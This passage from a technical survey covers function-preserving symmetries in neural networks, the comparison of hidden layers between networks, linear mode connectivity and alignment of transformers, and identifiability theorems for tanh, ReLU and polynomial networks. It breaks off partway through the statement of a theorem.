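The general class contains the other three, but the four classes do not form a single nested chain. Every minimum-weight-norm solution is a least-squares solution, though a minimum-representation-norm solution may not be, because nothing constrains how its first layer maps input directions that never occur. The two minimum-norm classes are the same when the inputs are "whitened", meaning their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

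The least-squares condition doesn't restrict the hidden layer on the training data because it only concerns how the network treats directions missing from those data. The two minimum-norm conditions remove the irrelevant inputs from the hidden layer and fix everything else except a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect dot products. With minimum representation norm, the similarity matrix reflects the part of the targets that a linear network can fit. With minimum weight norm, it mixes the structure of the targets with similarities among the inputs.

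In the two-dimensional example, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 4. In every network that attains it, W₁ is a rotation or reflection, so the similarity matrix is the same as the balanced network's.

Braun and colleagues showed how free the hidden layer is in the other two classes using a task with 16 items, each represented by a random input vector. The network had to output 31 yes-or-no facts about an item's place in a hierarchy. For example, a pea is alive and a plant but not an animal. With 16 hidden neurons, the activations for all the items form a 16 × 16 grid. They found a least-squares solution whose grid is a picture of an elephant. Its similarity matrix was also highly structured, but the structure came from the elephant, not the hierarchy. The grid of a minimum-representation-norm solution looked like noise, yet items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations.

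### Which differences a linear comparison detects

If two solutions differ only in Q, an invertible linear map takes one hidden layer to the other. The two layers are then identical under a comparison that ignores such maps, however different their similarity matrices are.

Differences in Γ₁ can remain under such a comparison. For the task with target x₁, another optimal network has the hidden layer (x₁, 0). We can compute this layer linearly from (x₁ + 5x₂, x₂), but we cannot do the reverse because (x₁, 0) omits x₂.

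This is consistent with the theorem about last layers, even though the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network is also its last-layer representation. The theorem requires a diversity condition, and its counterpart here is that the columns of W₂ are linearly independent. When they are, irrelevant inputs can't enter the hidden layer without changing the output. In the example, W₂ has two columns but only one row, so its columns are dependent and one direction of the hidden layer is free. This direction corresponds to the free part of f(x) that Marconato and colleagues describe for softmax models.

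Braun and colleagues also simulated how this affects comparisons between networks. They took networks with 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, trained on 4 examples, and moved the weights randomly for 100 steps within the set of optimal solutions. Then they used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The fit depended mainly on the class of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions, which carry irrelevant inputs, predicted other hidden layers well even when the functions differed. Minimum-norm solutions predicted least-squares ones poorly, even for the same function.

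Comparing similarity matrices didn't solve the problem. The correlation between two matrices varied unpredictably whenever one came from a least-squares solution. It was constant between minimum-norm solutions, but still imperfect if they minimised different norms. So neither a good nor a poor linear fit is reliable evidence about whether two networks compute the same function, unless we know what kind of solutions they are.

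### Why noise in the weights matters

Networks that compute the same function can still differ in how well they tolerate disturbances. Braun and colleagues asked which practical advantages would force a linear network's hidden layer to reflect its task.

Neither low error on new data nor robustness to input noise determines the hidden layer. The error depends only on the product W₂W₁, so two networks with the same product make the same errors whatever their hidden layers. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to each entry of the input raises the expected loss by ½σ²‖W₂W₁‖², which also depends only on the product. The least-squares solutions, including the elephant, minimise this increase.

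Noise in the weights is different because it enters each layer separately. Suppose every weight in the two-dimensional example receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected squared error of the output is about 0.0004 in the balanced network and 0.02 in the lopsided one, fifty times as much. The error is larger in the lopsided network because a hidden activation of 10 multiplies the noise in W₂, and a weight of 10 in W₂ multiplies the noise in W₁.

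Braun and colleagues prove that, for suitable noise levels in the two layers' weights, the expected loss grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimize this sum, so they are the most robust to that noise. For the same training data, these solutions all have the same similarity matrix, so their hidden layers differ at most by a rotation or reflection.

The guarantee is exact only at the optimum and weakens quickly away from it. In the example, setting W₁ to diag(1.1, 1/1.1) raises the sum of squared weights by less than 2%, from 4 to 4.07, but changes the diagonal entries of the similarity matrix from 1 and 1 to 1.21 and 0.83. The proof also takes the solutions as given, without assuming a particular learning algorithm, so it doesn't show whether training favours robust networks.

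### Simulations with nonlinear networks

No comparable description of all solutions exists for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using 50,000 training images and small starting weights. They then adjusted one network until its hidden activations for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment had to preserve the predicted digit for every training image, but not the probabilities, so this example shows less than the linear one.

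Braun and colleagues ran a stricter experiment, using changes that preserve the outputs exactly, at least on the training images. They applied four such changes to networks trained from eight random starts and measured the test error as they added noise.

| Change to the trained network | Effect of input noise | Effect of weight noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale up neurons' incoming weights and scale down their outgoing weights to match | Same as before | Worse |
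| Add neurons with random incoming weights and no effect on the output | Same as before | Worse |
| Duplicate neurons and halve their outgoing weights | Same as before | Worse, but the copies average out some of the noise |
| Alter the weights for input directions absent from the training images | Worse | Same as before |

With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. The results agree with the linear theory. The first three changes alter the hidden layer but not the function, so they affect the test error only when noise is added to the weights. The fourth keeps the hidden activations for the training images but changes how the network responds to other inputs, and input noise moves images in the directions where that response has changed. But the comparison covers only four hand-made variants of each trained network, so it doesn't establish that the trained network is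 the most robust of all the networks that compute the same function.

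## Weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged

Doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, whatever the rest of the network is. A change like this, which an architecture permits at every setting of the weights, is a function-preserving symmetry. Symmetries are a much narrower class than the invertible maps T of a hidden layer, because a symmetry can't involve adding neurons to undo a change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the known symmetries of common architectures, and for some architectures there are proofs that no others exist.

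### Reordering, rescaling and flipping neurons

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's function. The two activations switch positions, and the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, so at least that many sets of weights compute the same function, unless some of the neurons are identical.

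Rescaling works for ReLU because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For example,

3 · ReLU(2x) = 1.5 · ReLU(4x).

At x = 1 the neuron's activation is 2 on the left and 4 on the right, but the output is 6 on both sides. The factor must be positive, because a negative one would turn the neuron on for inputs where it was off.

The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, doesn't allow rescaling, because tanh(2z) is not a multiple of tanh(z). But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so one can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together:

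3 · tanh(2x) = −3 · tanh(−2x).

The activation then changes sign for every input. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that many transformers use, allows neither change, and its neurons can only be reordered.

Godfrey and colleagues derive all of these from one condition. An invertible matrix A applied before the nonlinear function σ must have the same effect as some matrix B applied after it:

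σ(Az) = Bσ(z).

The next layer can then cancel B. For ReLU, the matrices that qualify are exactly those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. In a linear network, σ is the identity, so every invertible matrix qualifies, which gives the hidden layer much more freedom than in a ReLU network.

They also checked the condition on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer of the trained network just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

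### Attention heads and the residual stream

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, W_Q, to get a query, and by another, W_K, to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much one position attends to another. These scores depend only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so for any invertible matrix M one can replace

W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K M⁻ᵀ.

The queries and keys change, but the attention scores stay the same. The same kind of change works for the value matrix W_V, which extracts the information to be moved, and the output matrix W_O, which writes it to the residual stream. Replacing them with W_V M and M⁻¹W_O changes the head's values but not its output. The order of the heads is also arbitrary, because the layer adds their outputs together.

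Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that position encodings can restrict these choices. Many language models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position in the text. The rotations come between M and M⁻¹, so M and M⁻¹ cancel only if M commutes with the rotations, which most matrices don't.

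Transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer, which makes it harder to rotate the whole stream without changing the network's function. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, but rotating before applying the gains generally gives a different result from rotating after. Suppose the gains are 3 and 1 and the vector after division is (1, 1). Applying the gains gives (3, 1), and a quarter turn then gives (−1, 3). In the other order, the quarter turn gives (−1, 1) and the gains then give (−3, 1).

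The solution is to multiply the gains into the next weight matrix and set the gains to 1. One can then freely rotate the stream and the matrices connected to it. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. The matrices that write to the stream can do this subtraction instead, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm without changing the function.

### How symmetries affect similarity scores

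The table compares a network with a copy of itself that differs only by one symmetry. "Neuron by neuron" means correlating each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same position in the other. For attention heads, the scores apply to the queries, keys and values.

| Symmetry | Mean canonical correlation | CKA | Neuron by neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder neurons | Perfect | Perfect | Lower |
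| Rescale ReLU neurons by different factors | Perfect | Lower | Perfect |
| Flip the signs of tanh neurons | Perfect | Perfect | −1 for each flipped neuron |
| Apply M inside an attention head | Perfect | Lower | Lower |
| Rotate the residual stream | Perfect | Perfect | Lower |

CKA is a poor fit for ReLU layers because it counts rescaling as a difference, though rescaling is a symmetry, and ignores rotations that a ReLU layer could not produce. Godfrey and colleagues therefore designed a version of CKA that ignores only the symmetries of ReLU. They did the same for the Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer to match another as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Klabunde and colleagues explain that one can get the ReLU version by first scaling every neuron's activations to the same length and then restricting the rotations allowed.

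### Different coordinates, same computation

Suppose a symmetry produces a copy of a network in which a hidden layer's activations are multiplied by B and later layers undo the multiplication. Any experiment on the original then has a counterpart in the copy, because changing the activations from h to h* in the original has the same effect on the output as changing them from Bh to Bh* in the copy. So a symmetry cannot by itself give a network a different mechanism. The two XOR networks described earlier differ by more than a symmetry, because no map turns one hidden layer into the other.

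However, a symmetry invalidates claims about particular neurons. Suppose deleting neuron 5 stops a network from recognising cats. In a reordered copy, the neuron to delete might be number 12. After a rotation of the residual stream, there may be no single coordinate to delete, because the rotation mixes the coordinates.

This problem affects ReLU layers less because their symmetries can reorder and rescale neurons but cannot mix them. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this may justify the common practice of studying individual neurons. In a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, they found that individual neurons matched human concepts more often than random mixtures of neurons did. In a version without a ReLU at the layer they tested, mixtures matched concepts as often as individual neurons did.

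### Extra freedom at particular weights

Some changes preserve the function only if the weights have a certain form. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the conditions that allow such changes, inactive neurons and redundant neurons.

If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's function. The incoming weights of a "dead" ReLU neuron, whose input is never positive, can also change freely as long as the input never becomes positive.

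If two neurons have identical activations, changing their outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged as long as the sum of those weights stays the same, since 3 · ReLU(x) equals 2 · ReLU(x) + 1 · ReLU(x). If their outgoing weights are opposite, the neurons cancel, and their shared incoming weights can be anything.

Shifting outgoing weight between identical neurons preserves a network's function but, unlike a symmetry, can change how the network responds to interventions. Suppose two identical neurons have outgoing weights of 3 and 0 in one network and 1.5 and 1.5 in another. Deleting one of them removes either all or none of the pair's contribution in the first network but half of it in the second, so relabelling the neurons can't make the results agree.

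Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a less obvious case, in which a ReLU neuron is on for every input it can receive and so behaves like a linear one. If x is never negative, then

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x) = ReLU(1 − x) + 2 · ReLU(x) − 1.

Each side is a network with two hidden neurons. One of the left side's neurons is active only when x is above 1, while its counterpart on the right is active only when x is below 1. The always-on neuron ReLU(x) compensates for the difference between them. Always-on neurons need not be rare. The inputs to a ReLU network's later layers are never negative, so any neuron there with no negative incoming weights or bias is always on.

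Spare neurons also connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. Reordering alone gives no gradual path from one set of weights to another. Zhao and colleagues describe a proof that adding one neuron per layer to a tanh network with no spare neurons joins all the reordered copies into a single connected set. The extra neuron can start as a duplicate of another and gradually take over its outgoing weights. The other neuron's incoming weights can then change without affecting the output. Repeating this lets the neurons trade places while the output stays the same throughout.

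Other weight changes, called data-dependent symmetries, preserve the outputs only for particular inputs. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated search for these symmetries, which found some in pretrained transformers.

### Testing whether trained networks are copies of each other

Two networks trained from different seeds have at least slightly different outputs, so they can only be approximate copies of each other up to symmetry. The usual test applies symmetries to one network to bring its weights close to the other's, then averages the two sets of weights. If the networks were exact copies up to symmetry and the alignment were perfect, both would have the same weights, and so would every network on the straight line between them.

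Averaging the weights of two networks without first aligning their neurons can fail completely, even when the networks differ only in the order of their neurons. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x. Its first neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and its second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the neurons leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped versions makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

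Researchers measure the failure by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line between two networks minus the average loss of the two endpoints. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are called "linearly mode connected". *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports barriers, measured in accuracy instead of loss, for 1,225 unaligned pairs of small transformers trained on a problem in number theory, each about 99% accurate. The worst network on the line between a pair was wrong 56% of the time on average, and at least 18% of the time for every pair.

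In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering neurons is enough to remove the barriers between sufficiently wide networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes versions of this claim. The weak version allows a different reordering for every pair of networks, while a stronger one requires a single reordering of each network that works with all the others.

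The best-known support for the conjecture comes from *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which introduced three alignment algorithms and found zero barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. The paper also gave a counterexample to the idea that reordering always leaves just one low-loss region. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) adds that the zero barriers required networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard design.

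Kiss and colleagues aligned 50 pairs of ResNets at each of several widths. At the standard width and twice that width, the barriers stayed large. At 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way from one network towards its aligned partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, and accuracy then fell towards the midpoint. Moving the same fraction of the way in a random direction had almost no effect. Accuracy would have been constant along the line if the partners had been perfectly aligned copies, so the rise and fall show that they still differed. The rise suggests that each network had learned something useful that the other had not.

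### Aligning transformers

For transformers, reordering alone leaves substantial barriers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rotated the residual stream. They trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and six-layer versions of GPT-2 on a collection of books, then compared several ways of aligning them. One method matched neurons by their activations, and another matched the weights directly. "Learned" alignment started from the matched weights and adjusted the symmetry transformations by gradient descent to reduce the loss of the averaged network.

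| Alignment | Barrier, vision transformer | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Match activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Match weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, but only reordering the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 0.41 is still noticeable in a language model. It multiplies perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 1.5.

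The table also shows that a high barrier may only mean the search missed a good alignment. Even finding the best reordering is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithms return approximate answers. Theus and colleagues found that learning hardly changed the reorderings from weight matching. Nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

Li and Shen extended the method to language models with up to seven billion weights. They applied symmetry transformations to both networks instead of only one, and included the matrices M inside the attention heads. They tested two open language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. Between two versions of Pythia, alignment cut the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18. These versions differed in more than their seeds, because one was trained on the same text collection as the other but with duplicates removed. Between two versions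 of OLMo, the barrier fell from 8.10 to 1.53, but a barrier of 1.53 still multiplies perplexity by more than four.

The low barrier for Pythia overstates how closely the networks match. Li and Shen fitted the alignment on text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other text from it. Symmetries can't change what either original network does, but the choice of alignment changes the networks in between, and these became better at WikiText. Perplexity was about 13 for both originals, fell to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line, and rose to 15.7 at the midpoint. The loss rises by 0.48 when measured from the lowest point on the line, compared with 0.18 when measured from the originals.

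The gap is larger on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-410M scored 81.5%, while an interpolated network scored 31.5% without alignment and 60.0% with it. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task, alignment raised the score only from 55.4% to 55.7%, compared with 66.4% for the original.

### Removing the symmetries before training

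Researchers can also build networks with fewer symmetries. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) reports that such networks can be linearly connected without any alignment. This supports the view that symmetries cause much of the loss barrier between ordinary networks.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies designs that hold some weights at fixed random values, so that no two neurons are interchangeable. Removing the exact symmetry isn't always enough to keep neurons' roles the same across seeds, because a neuron that gets no input from one pixel may be able to recover that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels and still take over another neuron's role. Neurons keep the same roles when trading them would require much larger weights.

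Large fixed weights have this effect, but they also limit what the network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the fixed weights dominate, a layer's activations change almost linearly along the line between two trained networks. So averaging may work in these designs partly because training changes so little, which makes them weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

### Comparing the hidden layers directly

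A barrier measures the loss of averaged networks, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden layers. Godfrey and colleagues tested the layers directly by joining the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. The connecting layer could only reorder neurons and multiply each by a positive number. They used 32 pairs of networks, which had different seeds and an average accuracy of about 91%.

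The joined network lost less than about ten percentage points of accuracy at most layers. The loss was significantly smaller when the connecting layer could apply any linear map. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much of the difference between the hidden layers of networks trained from two seeds, but one network's neurons are not simply the other's in a different order.

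## When a function determines its network's weights

If reordering, rescaling and the other symmetries are the only weight changes that preserve a network's function, then the function determines the weights up to those symmetries. It also determines every hidden layer to the same extent, because the weights fix the activations. Mathematicians have proved this for several kinds of network. The proofs assume that the two networks agree on every possible input, usually that they have the same architecture, and that their weights don't have certain special forms. These assumptions are much stronger than equal outputs on a dataset, so the proofs don't contradict the finding that networks with equal outputs can have very different hidden layers.

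### Tanh networks

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved such a theorem for tanh networks with one hidden layer. If two of these networks compute the same function and neither could do so with fewer neurons, then reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one set of weights into the other.

For a single input x, one can see why by letting x be complex. A neuron contributes a · tanh(wx + b), which becomes infinite at evenly spaced points on a vertical line in the complex plane. The position of the line gives b/w, the spacing of the points gives |w|, and the function's growth near each point gives a/w. These values determine a, b and w up to flipping all three signs together, which is the sign-flip symmetry. If several neurons share a line, the one with the largest |w| has the points closest to the real axis, so one can identify it first and subtract it.

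Charles Fefferman extended the result to tanh networks of any depth in 1994, also by studying where the function becomes infinite. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, explain that his theorem doesn't assume equal depths or widths, because the function determines those too. But the theorem requires every weight and bias to be nonzero, the biases within a layer to differ in size, and the ratios of certain weights not to be simple fractions. Random weights meet these conditions with probability one, but a network with missing connections or zero biases does not.

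Vlačić and Bölcskei wanted a weaker condition, namely that no two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias. They prove that this is enough for a specially constructed family of nonlinear functions, some of which are as close as one likes to tanh or to clipped ReLU, which limits its input to the range from 0 to 1. It isn't enough for clipped ReLU itself. If ρ is clipped ReLU, then for every x

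ρ(x) − ½ρ(2x) − ½ρ(2x − 1) = 0,

so three different neurons can add up to nothing.

If we replace ρ with a constructed function that never differs from it by more than a millionth, the three neurons add up to at most two millionths. The theorem distinguishes a network with these neurons from one without them only by this tiny difference in output. A theorem about exactly equal functions can therefore imply very little about networks whose outputs are nearly equal.

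### How folds reveal the neurons of a ReLU network

ReLU networks need a different argument. The graph of a ReLU network with two inputs is a surface of flat pieces that meet along folds, and each fold lies where some neuron switches on or off.

A first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, and the line's position determines the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. If the network has only one hidden layer, the slope of its output changes at the line by the neuron's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. This product doesn't determine how the scale is split between the incoming and outgoing weights, which is the rescaling symmetry.

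A second-layer neuron has a bent fold. Its input comes from the first layer, so the fold changes direction where it crosses the fold of a first-layer neuron that feeds into it. When one fold goes straight through a crossing and the other bends, the bent one belongs to the later layer. The size of the bend depends on the weight that connects the two neurons. Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1).

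The second-layer neuron's fold follows the horizontal line x₂ = 1 while x₁ is negative. It turns at (0, 1) onto the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1, then turns at (1, 0) and runs straight down. Both turns lie where a first-layer neuron switches on. The output is zero below and to the left of this fold, so the first-layer folds are visible only on the other side.

David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned these observations into a method for recovering a network's weights in 2020. It requires a region of inputs in which every fold is visible and the folds of neurons in adjacent layers cross. Even then, the last hidden layer can be ambiguous because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) fold in the same place. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives two networks that compute the same function:

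ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

Each neuron in the second network is on where its counterpart in the first is off. For the input (3, 0), the hidden layers are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 1), but both networks output −5. The replacement works because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and the three values of z in the first network always add to −4. Changing one weight slightly would usually break this coincidence.

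### Which ReLU architectures have identifiable weights

A network's weights are identifiable if any other weights that give the same architecture the same function differ from them only by reordering and positive rescaling. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights, meaning that any sufficiently small change to these weights leaves them identifiable. Earlier theorems of this kind required either hidden layers at least as wide as the input or layers that never get wider from one to the next.

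The proof builds a suitable network one layer at a time. Within a chosen region, each layer's folds are nearly parallel, and the next layer's folds cross all of them. At least one neuron in each layer is on for every input in the starting region, so no layer hides the folds of the layers before it. Small changes to the weights preserve these properties.

The theorem also gives the number of dimensions in which the function can vary, which is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two inputs, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and one output has 20 weights and biases. Each of its five hidden neurons can be rescaled, leaving 15 dimensions.

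"Most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not to the weights within one. Grillo and Montúfar leave open how large the identifiable set is, and they prove that many of the same architectures also have an open set of weights that are not identifiable, even though the function cannot be computed with fewer neurons in any layer. Their construction has two always-on neurons in the last hidden layer. If their activations are u and v, they can be replaced with 0.9u + 0.1v and 0.1u + 0.9v, and the next layer's weights can be adjusted to undo the mixing, so the hidden layer changes but the function does not.

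At special weights, a function may not even determine which layer produces a fold. Grillo and Montúfar give the example

min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)),

which has three folds that meet at a point. They write down three networks that compute it, and a different fold comes from the first layer in each.

### How common identifiable weights are

Gegenfurtner and colleagues answer the question of size for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two neurons and no more neurons than there are inputs. Apart from a set of weights with zero volume, the weights are identifiable unless the second hidden layer has one of these sign patterns:

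- A neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative, so it is never on.
- A neuron's incoming weights and bias are all positive, so it is always on.
- Every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, while its other incoming weights and its bias are negative.

The third pattern hides a first-layer fold, because the whole second layer is still off when the first-layer neuron switches on. One can then move the fold without changing the function. The same thing happens with one neuron per layer:

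ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x − ½) − ½).

Both sides equal ReLU(x − 1), but the first neuron switches on at 0 on the left and at ½ on the right.

If the hidden layers have n₁ and n₂ neurons, the identifiable share of the weights, measured by volume in a ball around zero, is at least

1 − n₂ · 2^(−n₁) − n₁ · 2^(−n₁n₂)

and at most (1 − 2^(−(n₁+1)))^n₂. With ten neurons in each layer, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5%. With ten neurons in the first layer and 1,000 in the second, it is between 2% and 61%, because a wide second layer has more chances to include a neuron that is always on or always off. These figures treat positive and negative weights as equally likely, which may not be true after training. The same analysis gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function.

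Checking each part of a deeper network separately doesn't establish that the whole network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that in some networks with three hidden layers, the first two layers are identifiable together, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. This can happen because the first layer restricts the values that reach the later ones. For example, a neuron might switch off only for values that the earlier layers never produce, so it is always on in the full network.

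For networks that raise each neuron's input to a fixed power, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* that the whole network is identifiable if every pair of adjacent layers is. In some cases, the pair must be identifiable even with fewer inputs than it really has. The result allows a finite number of solutions besides those from reordering and rescaling neurons. It holds for all weights except a set of zero volume, whereas a ReLU architecture can have large regions of identifiable weights and large regions of unidentifiable ones.

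The power and the widths both matter. Two squaring neurons with one output are not identifiable, because

x² + y² = ½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)².

Cubing the inputs instead of squaring them removes this ambiguity for typical weights, and so does adding a second output. Squaring is enough for deep networks without biases whose layers never get wider, as long as they have more than one output. With a single output, the last hidden layer needs a power of at least three.

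### Symmetric functions and symmetric layers

Identifiability also has consequences for the structure of a single network. Suppose a classifier gives the same output for an image x and its mirror image Mx, where M is the matrix that swaps left and right. Replacing the first-layer weights W₁ with W₁M gives a network with the same function. If the weights are identifiable, the old and new weights can differ only by a symmetry, so for a tanh network

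W₁M = PW₁,

where P reorders neurons and flips signs. The same P leaves the biases unchanged, so mirroring the image changes the hidden layer from h to Ph. Every neuron must therefore have a partner that responds to the mirrored image as it responds to the original, possibly with the opposite sign, or be its own partner.

Shahverdi and colleagues prove this for every layer of a network and for other transformations, including cases where the output changes along with the input. Their theorem allows inactive or redundant neurons, as long as the weights of the smaller network without them are identifiable.

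Researchers trained four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 either to classify images or to reproduce them. During the second half of training, they penalized outputs, but not hidden layers, that did not respect left–right mirroring. The first nonlinear function was tanh in some networks and GELU in others. They then looked for a linear map from the activations for an input to those for its mirror image, and measured the map's relative error on random noise images.

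| Task and first nonlinear function | Error after the first layer | Error after the next linear layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce images, tanh | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Reproduce images, GELU | 40% | 11% |
| Classify images, tanh | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| Classify images, GELU | 19% | 6.4% |

For comparison, the first-layer error of the tanh classifier was 48% for up–down mirroring, which the penalty did not cover. The errors alone don't confirm the theorem's prediction, because the fitted map could be any matrix, not just one that reorders neurons and flips signs. The first-layer weights of the tanh networks are stronger evidence, because they formed patterns that were either symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the sign reversed.

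In the GELU networks, many patterns had a negated copy instead. GELU, like ReLU, satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so a neuron and its negated copy can together pass a number through the layer unchanged. The next linear layer combines their outputs, which explains why the error falls there. A network with a GELU or ReLU layer can therefore treat mirrored images alike without the neuron-by-neuron structure that the theorem predicts for tanh.

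### Why hidden layers can still differ

Many examples of equal outputs with different hidden layers involve networks that agree only on some inputs. The two XOR networks described earlier match on all four inputs of the task, but for the input (½, ½) one outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. They compute different functions, so theorems about equal functions don't apply to them. Linear networks do compute equal functions with very different hidden layers, but every invertible map is a symmetry of a linear layer, so a theorem that determines weights only up to symmetry allows these differences.

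Other examples use extra neurons. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, the known symmetries can change that layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons, or by reversing these steps. For ReLU, every fold in the function requires at least one neuron that switches on or off there. Theiss and colleagues call these neurons' features essential and all others auxiliary. The effects of auxiliary features on the output either cancel or combine into something linear.

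Auxiliary features can dominate a comparison of hidden layers. If a neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 1,000 multiplies its contribution to the similarity matrix by a million. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of similarity scores possible for a single function grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If the number of test images is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, the correlation with almost any chosen similarity matrix can be made arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 images, 4,949 extra neurons are enough.

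This largely reconciles the two sets of results. With no spare neurons and typical weights, the function can determine the hidden layer almost completely. In a wider network, it determines some features that the hidden layer must contain, but not which other features are present or how strongly each feature appears. Choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares can remove this freedom, as it does in linear networks. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, all such solutions have the same similarity matrix at every sufficiently large width, and that each essential feature contributes to this matrix in proportion to its contribution to the function.

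### Two language models

None of these theorems covers a standard language model. According to Shahverdi and colleagues, identifiability is an open problem for deep networks with ordinary softmax attention. The proof they cite for attention covers networks with one head per layer and no softmax. Their own theory also excludes skip connections, the additions that create the residual stream. Skip connections make weights harder to identify because setting a block's output to zero effectively removes a layer.

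Even with a suitable theorem, two language models trained from different seeds would fail its main condition, because their output distributions are not exactly equal. They would have the same architecture, as the theorem requires, but models of different sizes or from different developers usually don't. Their weights may also have one of the special forms the theorem excludes, since large networks have room for redundant neurons and attention heads.

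Language models pose a further difficulty because tracing folds requires inputs that can vary continuously, but each token has one fixed embedding. Two models could therefore agree on every possible text and still differ on the vectors between embeddings. For language models, "every possible input" would have to include these vectors, which correspond to no text.

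## Whether the last layer constrains earlier layers of the residual stream

The theorems that recover weights from a function require equal outputs on every possible input. Nelson and colleagues prove a result about hidden layers that requires equal outputs only on the data. It puts no direct condition on individual weights, but it assumes that the layers after the hidden layer nearly preserve distances. The hidden layers of two such networks are then nearly the same up to a rigid motion, which is a rotation or reflection combined with a shift.

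### The theorem

As before, h(x) is the hidden layer and r stands for all the layers after it. Suppose two networks have equal outputs, so r(h(x)) = r′(h′(x)) for every input x in the data. A number L measures how much the later layers distort distances. For any two nearby hidden vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖r(u) − r(v)‖ ≤ (1 + L) · ‖u − v‖,

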